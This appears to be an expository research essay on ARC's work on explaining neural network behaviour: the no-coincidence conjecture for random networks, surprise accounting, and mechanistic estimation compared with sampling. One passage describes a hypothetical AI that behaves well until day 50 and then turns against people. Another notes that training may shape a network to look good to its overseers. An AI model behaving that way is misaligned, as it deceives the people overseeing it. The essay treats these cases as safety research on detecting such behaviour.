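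We can settle it by repeating the count that ARC made for P. Hold the hidden layers fixed and look at the last layer's weights. Flipping the sign of all the weights into one output neuron is as likely as not flipping them, and it flips that neuron's output. So each output is negative with chance exactly 1/2, independently of the others, and all $n$ are negative with chance exactly $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ inputs. The expected number of all-negative outputs is therefore

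$$2^n \cdot 2^{-n} = 1.$$

For ARC's circuits the corresponding number is $2^n$, which is why having no witness at all is outrageous. One expected witness is a different matter. If the outputs on different inputs were independent, the network would have the property with probability

$$\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^{2^n} \approx \frac1e \approx 37\%.$$

A verifier can exist only if this figure is at most 1%, so the conjecture as stated is almost certainly false, for a reason unrelated to explanations. No corrected statement seems to have appeared by December 2026.

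The leftover dependence between outputs makes things worse for the conjecture. Because of the sign flips, a network is as likely to miss the all-negative pattern as any other, so the chance that the property holds equals the average share of the $2^n$ sign patterns that a network never produces. A random function misses 37% of the patterns. For the average share missed to fall below 1%, networks would have to send their $2^n$ inputs to more than 99% of the patterns on average, which means acting on signs almost like a reversible circuit.

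A tanh network of width $n$ very likely misses more sign patterns. In a network of width 100, two inputs with correlation 0.27 produce outputs that agree in sign on all 100 neurons about ten million times as often as independent outputs would. Pairs with correlation −0.27 hardly ever agree on all 100, but independent outputs already do so rarely that this decrease can't offset the increase. Inputs therefore share sign patterns more often and leave more patterns unused.

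ReLU is the extreme case. After 50 layers of width 100, two unrelated inputs give outputs that differ in sign on only about 5 of the 100 neurons, compared with about 50 if the outputs were independent. The outputs all cluster around one sign pattern, and nearly every network has the property. The expected number of all-negative outputs is still exactly 1, because the argument from sign flips works for any activation function. As with circuits that leave some wires untouched, the average does not reveal the problem.

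### A repair

The simplest correction is to look at fewer outputs. Let the property be that no input makes the first $n/2$ outputs all negative. Each input does so with chance $2^{-n/2}$, so we expect $2^{n/2}$ witnesses. If the outputs are close enough to independent, the property holds with probability about

$$e^{-2^{n/2}}.$$

With $n = 100$, there are about $10^{15}$ witnesses on average, but a random input has a $10^{-15}$ chance of being one, so $V$ can't find one by sampling. This setup is analogous to ARC's second attempt with ordinary circuits, which had twice as many input bits as output bits.

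The new property also passes Hilton's test that no network should have it by chance, once we fix the precision of the weights. Dunbar and Aaronson's statement doesn't specify a precision, although $V$ can only read a finite description. With 32 bits per weight and 50 layers, describing a network takes $1{,}600\,n^2$ bits. The expected number of networks that have the property by chance drops below one at $n = 42$ and then falls very fast.

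Changing the number of outputs isn't sufficient by itself, because "close enough to independent" has to hold for pairs of inputs. If two inputs have correlation $K$ in a given network, their first $m$ outputs are all negative together with chance

$$4^{-m}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin K\right)^m.$$

Chebyshev's inequality, which gave the bound on P for circuits, then works only if $K$ is much smaller than $1/m$ for typical pairs. With $m = 50$ outputs and hidden layers of width 100, $K$ is about 0.27 and the bound is useless. Hidden layers of width $n^3$, or a million, reduce $K$ to about 0.003. With 100 layers the bound is then roughly 0.4%, which is low enough for a verifier to be possible. This is an estimate for wide layers, not a theorem, but it shows that a polynomial width can be enough. The circuit calculation needed an exponentially small error because it used total variation distance.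 This calculation avoids that requirement mainly because the output neurons are exactly independent once the hidden layers are fixed.

Depth also matters, for the same reason that circuits of two-bit gates were a bad choice. In a tanh network with $\ell$ layers, a share $w_1^\ell$ of the output variance comes from a linear function of the input, which $V$ can compute by multiplying the weight matrices together. After ten layers this share is 49%. $V$ can set each input to whichever of +1 or −1 lowers the sum of the 50 linear parts. With $n = 100$, the resulting input has around a 1 in 190,000 chance of being a witness, so $V$ could find one by trying enough small variations. After 50 layers the linear share is 2.7%, and the same method succeeds about once in $10^{12}$ tries, which is a thousand times more often than blind sampling but still too rarely to be practical. A shallow tanh network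 would make even the repaired conjecture trivial, and a network might need more than 50 layers to resist a cleverer search.

### Negating the input

Every network in the conjecture is an odd function, whatever its weights. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ and there are no biases, replacing $x$ with $-x$ flips the sign of every activation, including the output. This makes $k = -1$ a fixed point of the correlation map. Dunbar and Aaronson exclude pairs $x$ and $-x$ from their theorem by requiring that no input be a multiple of another, but the inputs in their conjecture consist entirely of such pairs.

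It turns out not to affect the count. Group the inputs into $2^{n-1}$ pairs $\{x, -x\}$. A pair contains a witness if the output on $x$ is all negative or all positive, which has probability $2 \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{1-n}$. It can't contain two. If the pairs are otherwise independent, the chance that none contains a witness is

$$\left(1 - 2^{1-n}\right)^{2^{n-1}} \approx \frac1e,$$

the same as before. At $n = 10$ the two figures are 36.75% and 36.77%. The invariant is harmless for the repaired property as well, where half as many pairs each have twice the chance.

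In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at ARC study a related problem, which is to estimate a single random network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights, without running it on any inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of the kind described here.) The same symmetry makes this average 0 for every tanh network without biases, because the outputs for $x$ and $-x$ cancel. They therefore add random biases so that there is something to estimate.

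The biases break the symmetry, but they also make the outputs on different inputs correlated. A bias is the same for every input, so it acts like an activation function with a nonzero mean. With Wu and colleagues' settings, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.13 after one more layer. They also chose the variances so that the slope of the correlation map at 1 is exactly 1, so the correlation slowly approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. This ensemble would be a poor choice for the no-coincidence conjecture, but it suits their purpose, since they need a network whose average output is hard to guess and don't care whether its outputs on different inputs are alike. Most of their experiments use plain ReLU, which has the same problem.

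For randomly initialised networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method provably reaches a given accuracy about $n$ times as fast as sampling, provided the target is strict enough. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, its advantage over sampling was around a thousandfold with two hidden layers and ten- to a hundredfold with four, but with eight it did worse than sampling in some settings. The method takes only the weights as input, with no advice. It relies on the weights being random, and the guarantees don't extend to trained networks.

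### Random networks and simple functions

Before anyone applied ARC's conjecture to networks, researchers had noticed that random networks don't behave like random functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the best-known result, from Pérez and colleagues in 2019. Many different weight settings give the same function, and some functions are orders of magnitude more likely to be drawn than others. Theoretical and experimental evidence suggests that a function's probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd also reported a bias towards simple functions in 2019. Dunbar and Aaronson cite that work as evidence about ReLU networks, but they also cite a 2016 analysis by Poole and colleagues, which suggests that tanh networks favour complex functions.

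The mean of the activation function gives a simple explanation for that contrast. The explanation also agrees with experiments by Teney and colleagues (2024), who argued that "random networks are not random functions". According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), they traced the networks' bias towards simple functions to the nonlinearity, the residual connections and the layer normalisation, and in 2025 they designed activation functions that favour complex functions instead. Joudaki and Hofmann had already calculated how those three components affect the correlation. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) extends the work on activation functions by searching automatically for ones whose bias suits a given task. None of these researchers were looking for an ensemble for ARC, but their work offers many candidates besides tanh.

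A mean-zero activation function does not remove every bias towards simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity, such as low frequency, low sensitivity to changes in the input, or a small number of linear pieces. The correlation map measures something close to sensitivity. By description length, every network in the ensemble is simple. A network with fifty layers of width 100 takes 16 million bits to write down, while a typical function from 100 bits to 100 bits takes about $10^{32}$.

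A bias in the ensemble is a problem for the conjecture if it makes the property common or makes witnesses easy to find. ReLU's bias makes the property common, and the linear part of a shallow tanh network makes witnesses easy to find. A short description by itself does neither, and ARC's circuits also have short descriptions.

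## Choosing the baseline for explaining a trained network

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the network's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data. ARC wants to explain why the loss ends up so low, which requires choosing a baseline for what we would have expected otherwise. The baseline could be random guessing, a network with random weights, or the same network partway through training. The amount left to explain differs greatly between the three.

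### Presuming independence

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, describes ARC's method for forming expectations, which is to treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, then revise the estimate.

ARC illustrates the rule with the circuit ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ AND $x_3$), whose three input bits are random. Each inner AND outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the two as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. But both take $x_2$ as an input. When the first outputs 1, $x_2$ must be 1, so the second outputs 1 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. The revised estimate is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$, which is exact.

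An argument can also consist of a single computed value. ARC's *Research update* estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any digit is computed, the best guess is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. The digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the estimate to $5 + 19 \cdot 4.5 = 90.5$, and the digit for $\sqrt{102}$ is 4, which lowers it back to 90. The true sum is 78. The guess for each remaining digit stays at 4.5 because nothing connects those digits to the ones already computed, whereas someone who treated the known digits as a sample would adjust that guess too.

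### Surprise accounting

Some explanations are better than others, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a way to score them in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry ten bits. The score is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

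The first term counts everything in the explanation that turned out to hold by chance. A lower total is better, so an observation is worth including only if it adds less surprise than it removes.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs, which would have probability 2^-256 if each output were a fair coin flip.

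| Observations so far | Cost | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final OR takes one bit to describe and removes about 150 bits of surprise, since an OR of two random bits is 1 three quarters of the time. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and removes 15.08, so on its own it gains almost nothing. But together with the last observation, which takes seven bits, it implies that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, which leaves no surprise. Hilton had built the circuit by copying and negating a random half, so he knew there was no further pattern to find. In general, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation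 used to produce the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

The method uses two baselines. The 256 bits come from treating the *outputs* as coin flips, while the 23 bits for the pattern come from treating the *gates* as coin flips between AND and OR, with or without a NOT on each wire. If we instead draw each gate from all 16 functions of two bits, which makes separate NOT gates unnecessary, the same pattern takes four bits for each of the seven pairs of gates and four for the final gate. The total is then 32 bits, although the circuit and the reason for its behaviour are the same. ARC has no principled way to choose between these ensembles.

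### Three baselines for one network

ARC has applied this accounting to a ten-weight network from *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks that ARC trained on simple tasks. The network is small enough to check by hand. It reads two random numbers and picks the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

A baseline of uniform outputs models each answer as a coin flip. A test on a million inputs then gives about 999,000 bits of surprise, and doubling the number of inputs doubles the surprise. But a network with ten weights stored at 32 bits each contains only 320 bits, so training can't have selected it by more than that. The baseline doesn't account for all the answers coming from the same ten weights.

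The explanation in *AlgZoo* uses about 40 bits, with random weights as the baseline. ARC checked the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them exceed 1 in absolute value (14 bits). On each of several regions of the input plane, the network computes a linear function of the two numbers. In four regions the correct coefficient has to be larger than the other (4 bits), and in two others the coefficients have to agree to within about one part in 2,048 (22 bits). Together these facts imply the low error rate, so random weights would achieve it with probability at least roughly $2^{-40}$.

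The third baseline is a hypothetical earlier stage of training at which all the signs and comparisons were already right, but the last two pairs of coefficients agreed only to within one part in 32. At that stage, the network would have been wrong about once in 200 tries. Improving the agreement from 1/32 to 1/2,048 takes six bits for each pair.

| Baseline | What it treats as random | Surprise |
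|---|---|---|
| Uniform outputs | A million separate answers | 999,000 bits |
| Random weights | The ten weights | About 40 bits |
| Partly trained network | The remaining imprecision | About 12 bits |

For larger networks, nobody can list the facts that matter, but one can try to measure how rare good weights are. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) defines a network's information content as the surprise of drawing weights at random and finding that they fit the data. If $K$ out of $N$ possible settings fit, this is $\log(N/K)$, so counting parameters overestimates it whenever many settings work. That is why the small network's figure is 40 bits and not 320. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates what share of weight space behaves like a given trained network. This share shrinks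 as a language model trains, so the surprise relative to random weights grows.

An explanation that starts from a partly trained baseline leaves out whatever the network had already learned, which may be what we most need to know. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu described an AI system that checks the date before every action, behaves well until day 50, and would turn against people after that. If training covers only the first 40 days, the explanation of its good behaviour has to include that the check always came out the same way. If the check later comes out differently, the explanation no longer applies, and we have a warning even if we can't tell what the system will do next. But if the baseline network already contained the check, an explanation of the network's later improvement needn't mention the check. This is another reason for ARC to record structure from the start of training.

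### A version of the conjecture for transformers

A reader of ARC's post on the no-coincidence conjecture sketched a version about low loss in transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. It uses a computable process that generates random text with much less entropy than uniformly random text. A transformer $T$ has the property if its average loss at predicting this text is low. The conjecture is that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier $V$ that accepts every such $T$ when given suitable advice, while for 99% of transformers, no advice makes $V$ accept.

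If $V$ can flip coins and the process generates text quickly, $V$ can easily tell good transformers from typical ones by ignoring the advice and testing $T$ on random texts. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that uniform guessing has a loss of $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits per token, and call a loss below 5 bits low. If we count any loss above 20 bits as 20, then 265 random texts are enough to estimate the average to within 2 bits with 99% confidence. According to the sketch, such a test can't work because a few inputs can't refute a claim about an average. That is true of strict refutation, but $V$ only has to separate the two groups.

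The requirement that $V$ be deterministic rules this out at first. Sampling on fixed inputs worked for circuits that always output 1 because such a circuit passes every test. But a transformer with a low average loss can still have a very high loss on the particular texts that $V$ uses, and completeness requires $V$ to accept it anyway.

But this obstacle is probably not real. There are at most $2^s$ transformers that take $s$ bits to describe, and the chance that a random list of texts gives the wrong verdict on any given one falls exponentially with the length of the list. Some single list of about $35s$ texts therefore gives the right verdict on all of them. $V$ still has to find such a list, and it can't rely on the advice to supply one. Most complexity theorists believe that there are pseudorandom generators with seeds short enough for $V$ to try every seed and average the results. If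 they are right, $V$ can estimate the average loss of any transformer deterministically, and the conjecture is trivially true for any ensemble in which 99% of transformers have a clearly higher loss.

For some ensembles, $V$ doesn't need the generator. The sketch doesn't specify a distribution for "99% of transformers", so suppose we draw the output weights so small that every token's score, from which the network computes its probability, stays between $-1$ and $1$. Every token then gets a probability of at most $e^2/50{,}000$, and the loss is at least 12.7 bits on every text. $V$ can accept as advice any text on which $T$'s loss is below 5 bits. A transformer with a low average loss must have such a text, and a random one never does. But a single example doesn't explain why $T$'s average loss is low. If the ensemble instead consisted of trained transformers, most would have the property,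 so no verifier could exist.

Property P is hard to check by sampling because a typical circuit violates it on only one input in $2^n$. An average loss can easily be estimated by sampling. A better version for transformers would concern an event too rare to show up in samples, such as the catastrophes whose probability ARC wants to estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

By November 2025, ARC had made sampling the standard to meet. *Competing with sampling* sets out ARC's *matching sampling principle*, the claim that for any kind of network there is a way to estimate its average output from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time.

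The full statement concerns a network $M_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, which reads a context $c$ and an input $x$, both random strings of bits. For each architecture $M$, there should be an estimator $G$ such that every $\theta$ has some explanation $\pi$, at most proportional to $\theta$ in length, with which $G$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\right]$$

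for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The right-hand side is the error we would get by averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and $G$ may take about as long as those runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 runs. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, $\pi$ could simply state the average output, but a short string can't contain the answers for all possible contexts.

$G$ also has to be *mechanistic*, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, $G$ must not assume that outputs it hasn't computed resemble those it has. For example, suppose a network with $n$-bit inputs outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, while an argument from its structure gives an estimated average of 0. A mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, whereas sampling would return 1. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short reason, but the explanation given to $G$ has to contain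 it.

The advice should describe structure and leave what can't be explained to $G$. In ARC's example, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1. The advice then contains only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and $G$ computes the 1,024 outputs. ARC wanted $V$ to take the same approach to circuits that leave their first $n$ bits unchanged.

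The statement above covers every $\theta$, so it involves no distribution over trained weights, but it doesn't require that the explanation can be found. ARC's "train and explain" version adds that requirement. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm, which is given the same seed and runs for about as long, produces the advice. $G$'s error then only has to be small on average over seeds, so the ensemble is the distribution of weights that training produces. For randomly initialised networks, the weights serve as the random context, and there is no advice.

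Hilton and colleagues hoped to replace the word "mechanistic" with a purely formal condition, that the estimator beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. The counterexample found by OpenAI's model ruled out the strongest version of this idea. The condition is also imperfect because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the network on evenly spread inputs, often meet it without being mechanistic.

### Results for random networks

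Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem describes a few fixed inputs under random weights. Wu and colleagues instead average over inputs for one fixed network at a time, then average the squared error over networks.

Their method describes the distribution of each layer's values by its *cumulants*, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far groups of neurons depart from a joint Gaussian distribution. The inputs are Gaussian, so their higher-order cumulants are all zero. The method computes the cumulants layer by layer, using the actual weights and a Hermite expansion of the activation function, and ignores most of those above some order $K$. This amounts to presuming that larger groups of neurons have no statistical dependence beyond what follows from the smaller groups.

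For a fixed depth and a large width $n$, the squared error falls like $1/n^K$. This scaling requires the method to treat powers of a single neuron's value separately, because a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself at any width. When Wu and colleagues left out the corrections for these powers, the error stopped falling with width.

The advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples require, their estimates were typically off by less than 30% of the true probability for events with a probability of around two in a million. A run of 5,695 samples would include such an event only about once in a hundred runs.

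Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, so at $K = 3$, doubling the depth could multiply the error by eight. But sampling gets easier with depth. In a very wide ReLU network, the formula for the correlation map implies that two unrelated inputs give outputs with a correlation of about 0.83 after eight layers and 0.97 after 32. The outputs then vary so little between inputs that a few samples are enough to estimate their average accurately.

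In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026), ARC acknowledges that the method breaks down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 deep, and contestants found that sampling still did better. The second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. That reduces $L/n$ from 1/8 to 1/64, which should favour mechanistic methods.

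### How the choice of ensemble comes back

The matching sampling principle avoids several of the problems that ensembles caused for the original conjecture. It doesn't need a property that random networks almost never have, and an ensemble that makes sampling easy doesn't make the principle trivial, because $G$ then has to be more accurate too. The principle also has no soundness requirement. $G$ may use its advice without checking it, so nobody has to specify the 99% of networks for which all advice must fail. ARC considered requiring a check, but expects that it would multiply the allowed running time by the size of $\theta$, which would be far too slow in practice.

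But the advice itself contains a new ensemble, as in ARC's best guess for circuits. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) suggests that the advice could specify a structured distribution over weights from which the trained weights look like a random draw. So a person or an algorithm has to choose an ensemble for every trained network. An ensemble that is too broad misses structure that matters, and one that contains only the network itself doesn't help estimate anything.

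A short description isn't enough to settle the choice of baseline. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* points out that a well-fitting network can be described by a random seed and the number of draws it took to find the network. Writing down this number almost always takes at most ten bits more than the information content. For *AlgZoo*'s ten-weight network, that would be around 50 bits instead of 320, but the description doesn't explain how the network works, and recovering the weights from it could take a trillion draws or more. ARC rules out such descriptions by requiring that a program rebuild the weights in time proportional to their size. ARC acknowledges that this requirement isn't quite right either. If a network begins by scrambling its own weights with a one-way function, the structure that matters may be in the scrambled values, and a compressed description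 of the original weights could miss it.

The inputs need a distribution too. Random bits and Gaussian numbers are easy to specify, but the distribution of what people type into a chatbot is not. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically. The reason is that training may have shaped the network to look good to its overseers, while nothing has optimised the inputs to fool anyone. The assumption about inputs seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for people who deliberately search for inputs that cause harm.

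### From random networks to trained ones

The obvious objection to this programme is that we may learn little about trained networks by studying typical random ones, because training searches for atypical weights. Even for *AlgZoo*'s network, which has only ten weights, the chance of randomly drawing one as good was around one in a trillion. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees no longer held once training had begun.

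ARC accepts that the method won't work unchanged on trained networks, where a few specific high-order cumulants can matter a great deal, because it drops them all. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each step of training, for instance by identifying which high-order cumulants have become important. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

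This answers the objection only if the inductive step exists, and ARC has made little progress so far toward finding one. In November 2025, ARC reported partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. For these networks, the advice lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The advice had room for all the coefficients, but ARC was still looking for an efficient way to compute the average output from them.

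*AlgZoo* shows that when all the weights are trained, even a network with a few hundred of them can be hard to explain. For the network with ten weights, a handful of operations gave an estimate as accurate as one from tens of thousands of samples. For one with 32 weights, ARC roughly matched sampling. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Before any analysis, the mechanistic estimate of its accuracy is 10%, the rate for random guessing. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number so far, but most of the others have too many connections to separate in this way. As of January 2026, ARC had no estimate for this network that was competitive with sampling, and said that finding one would be a major breakthrough.
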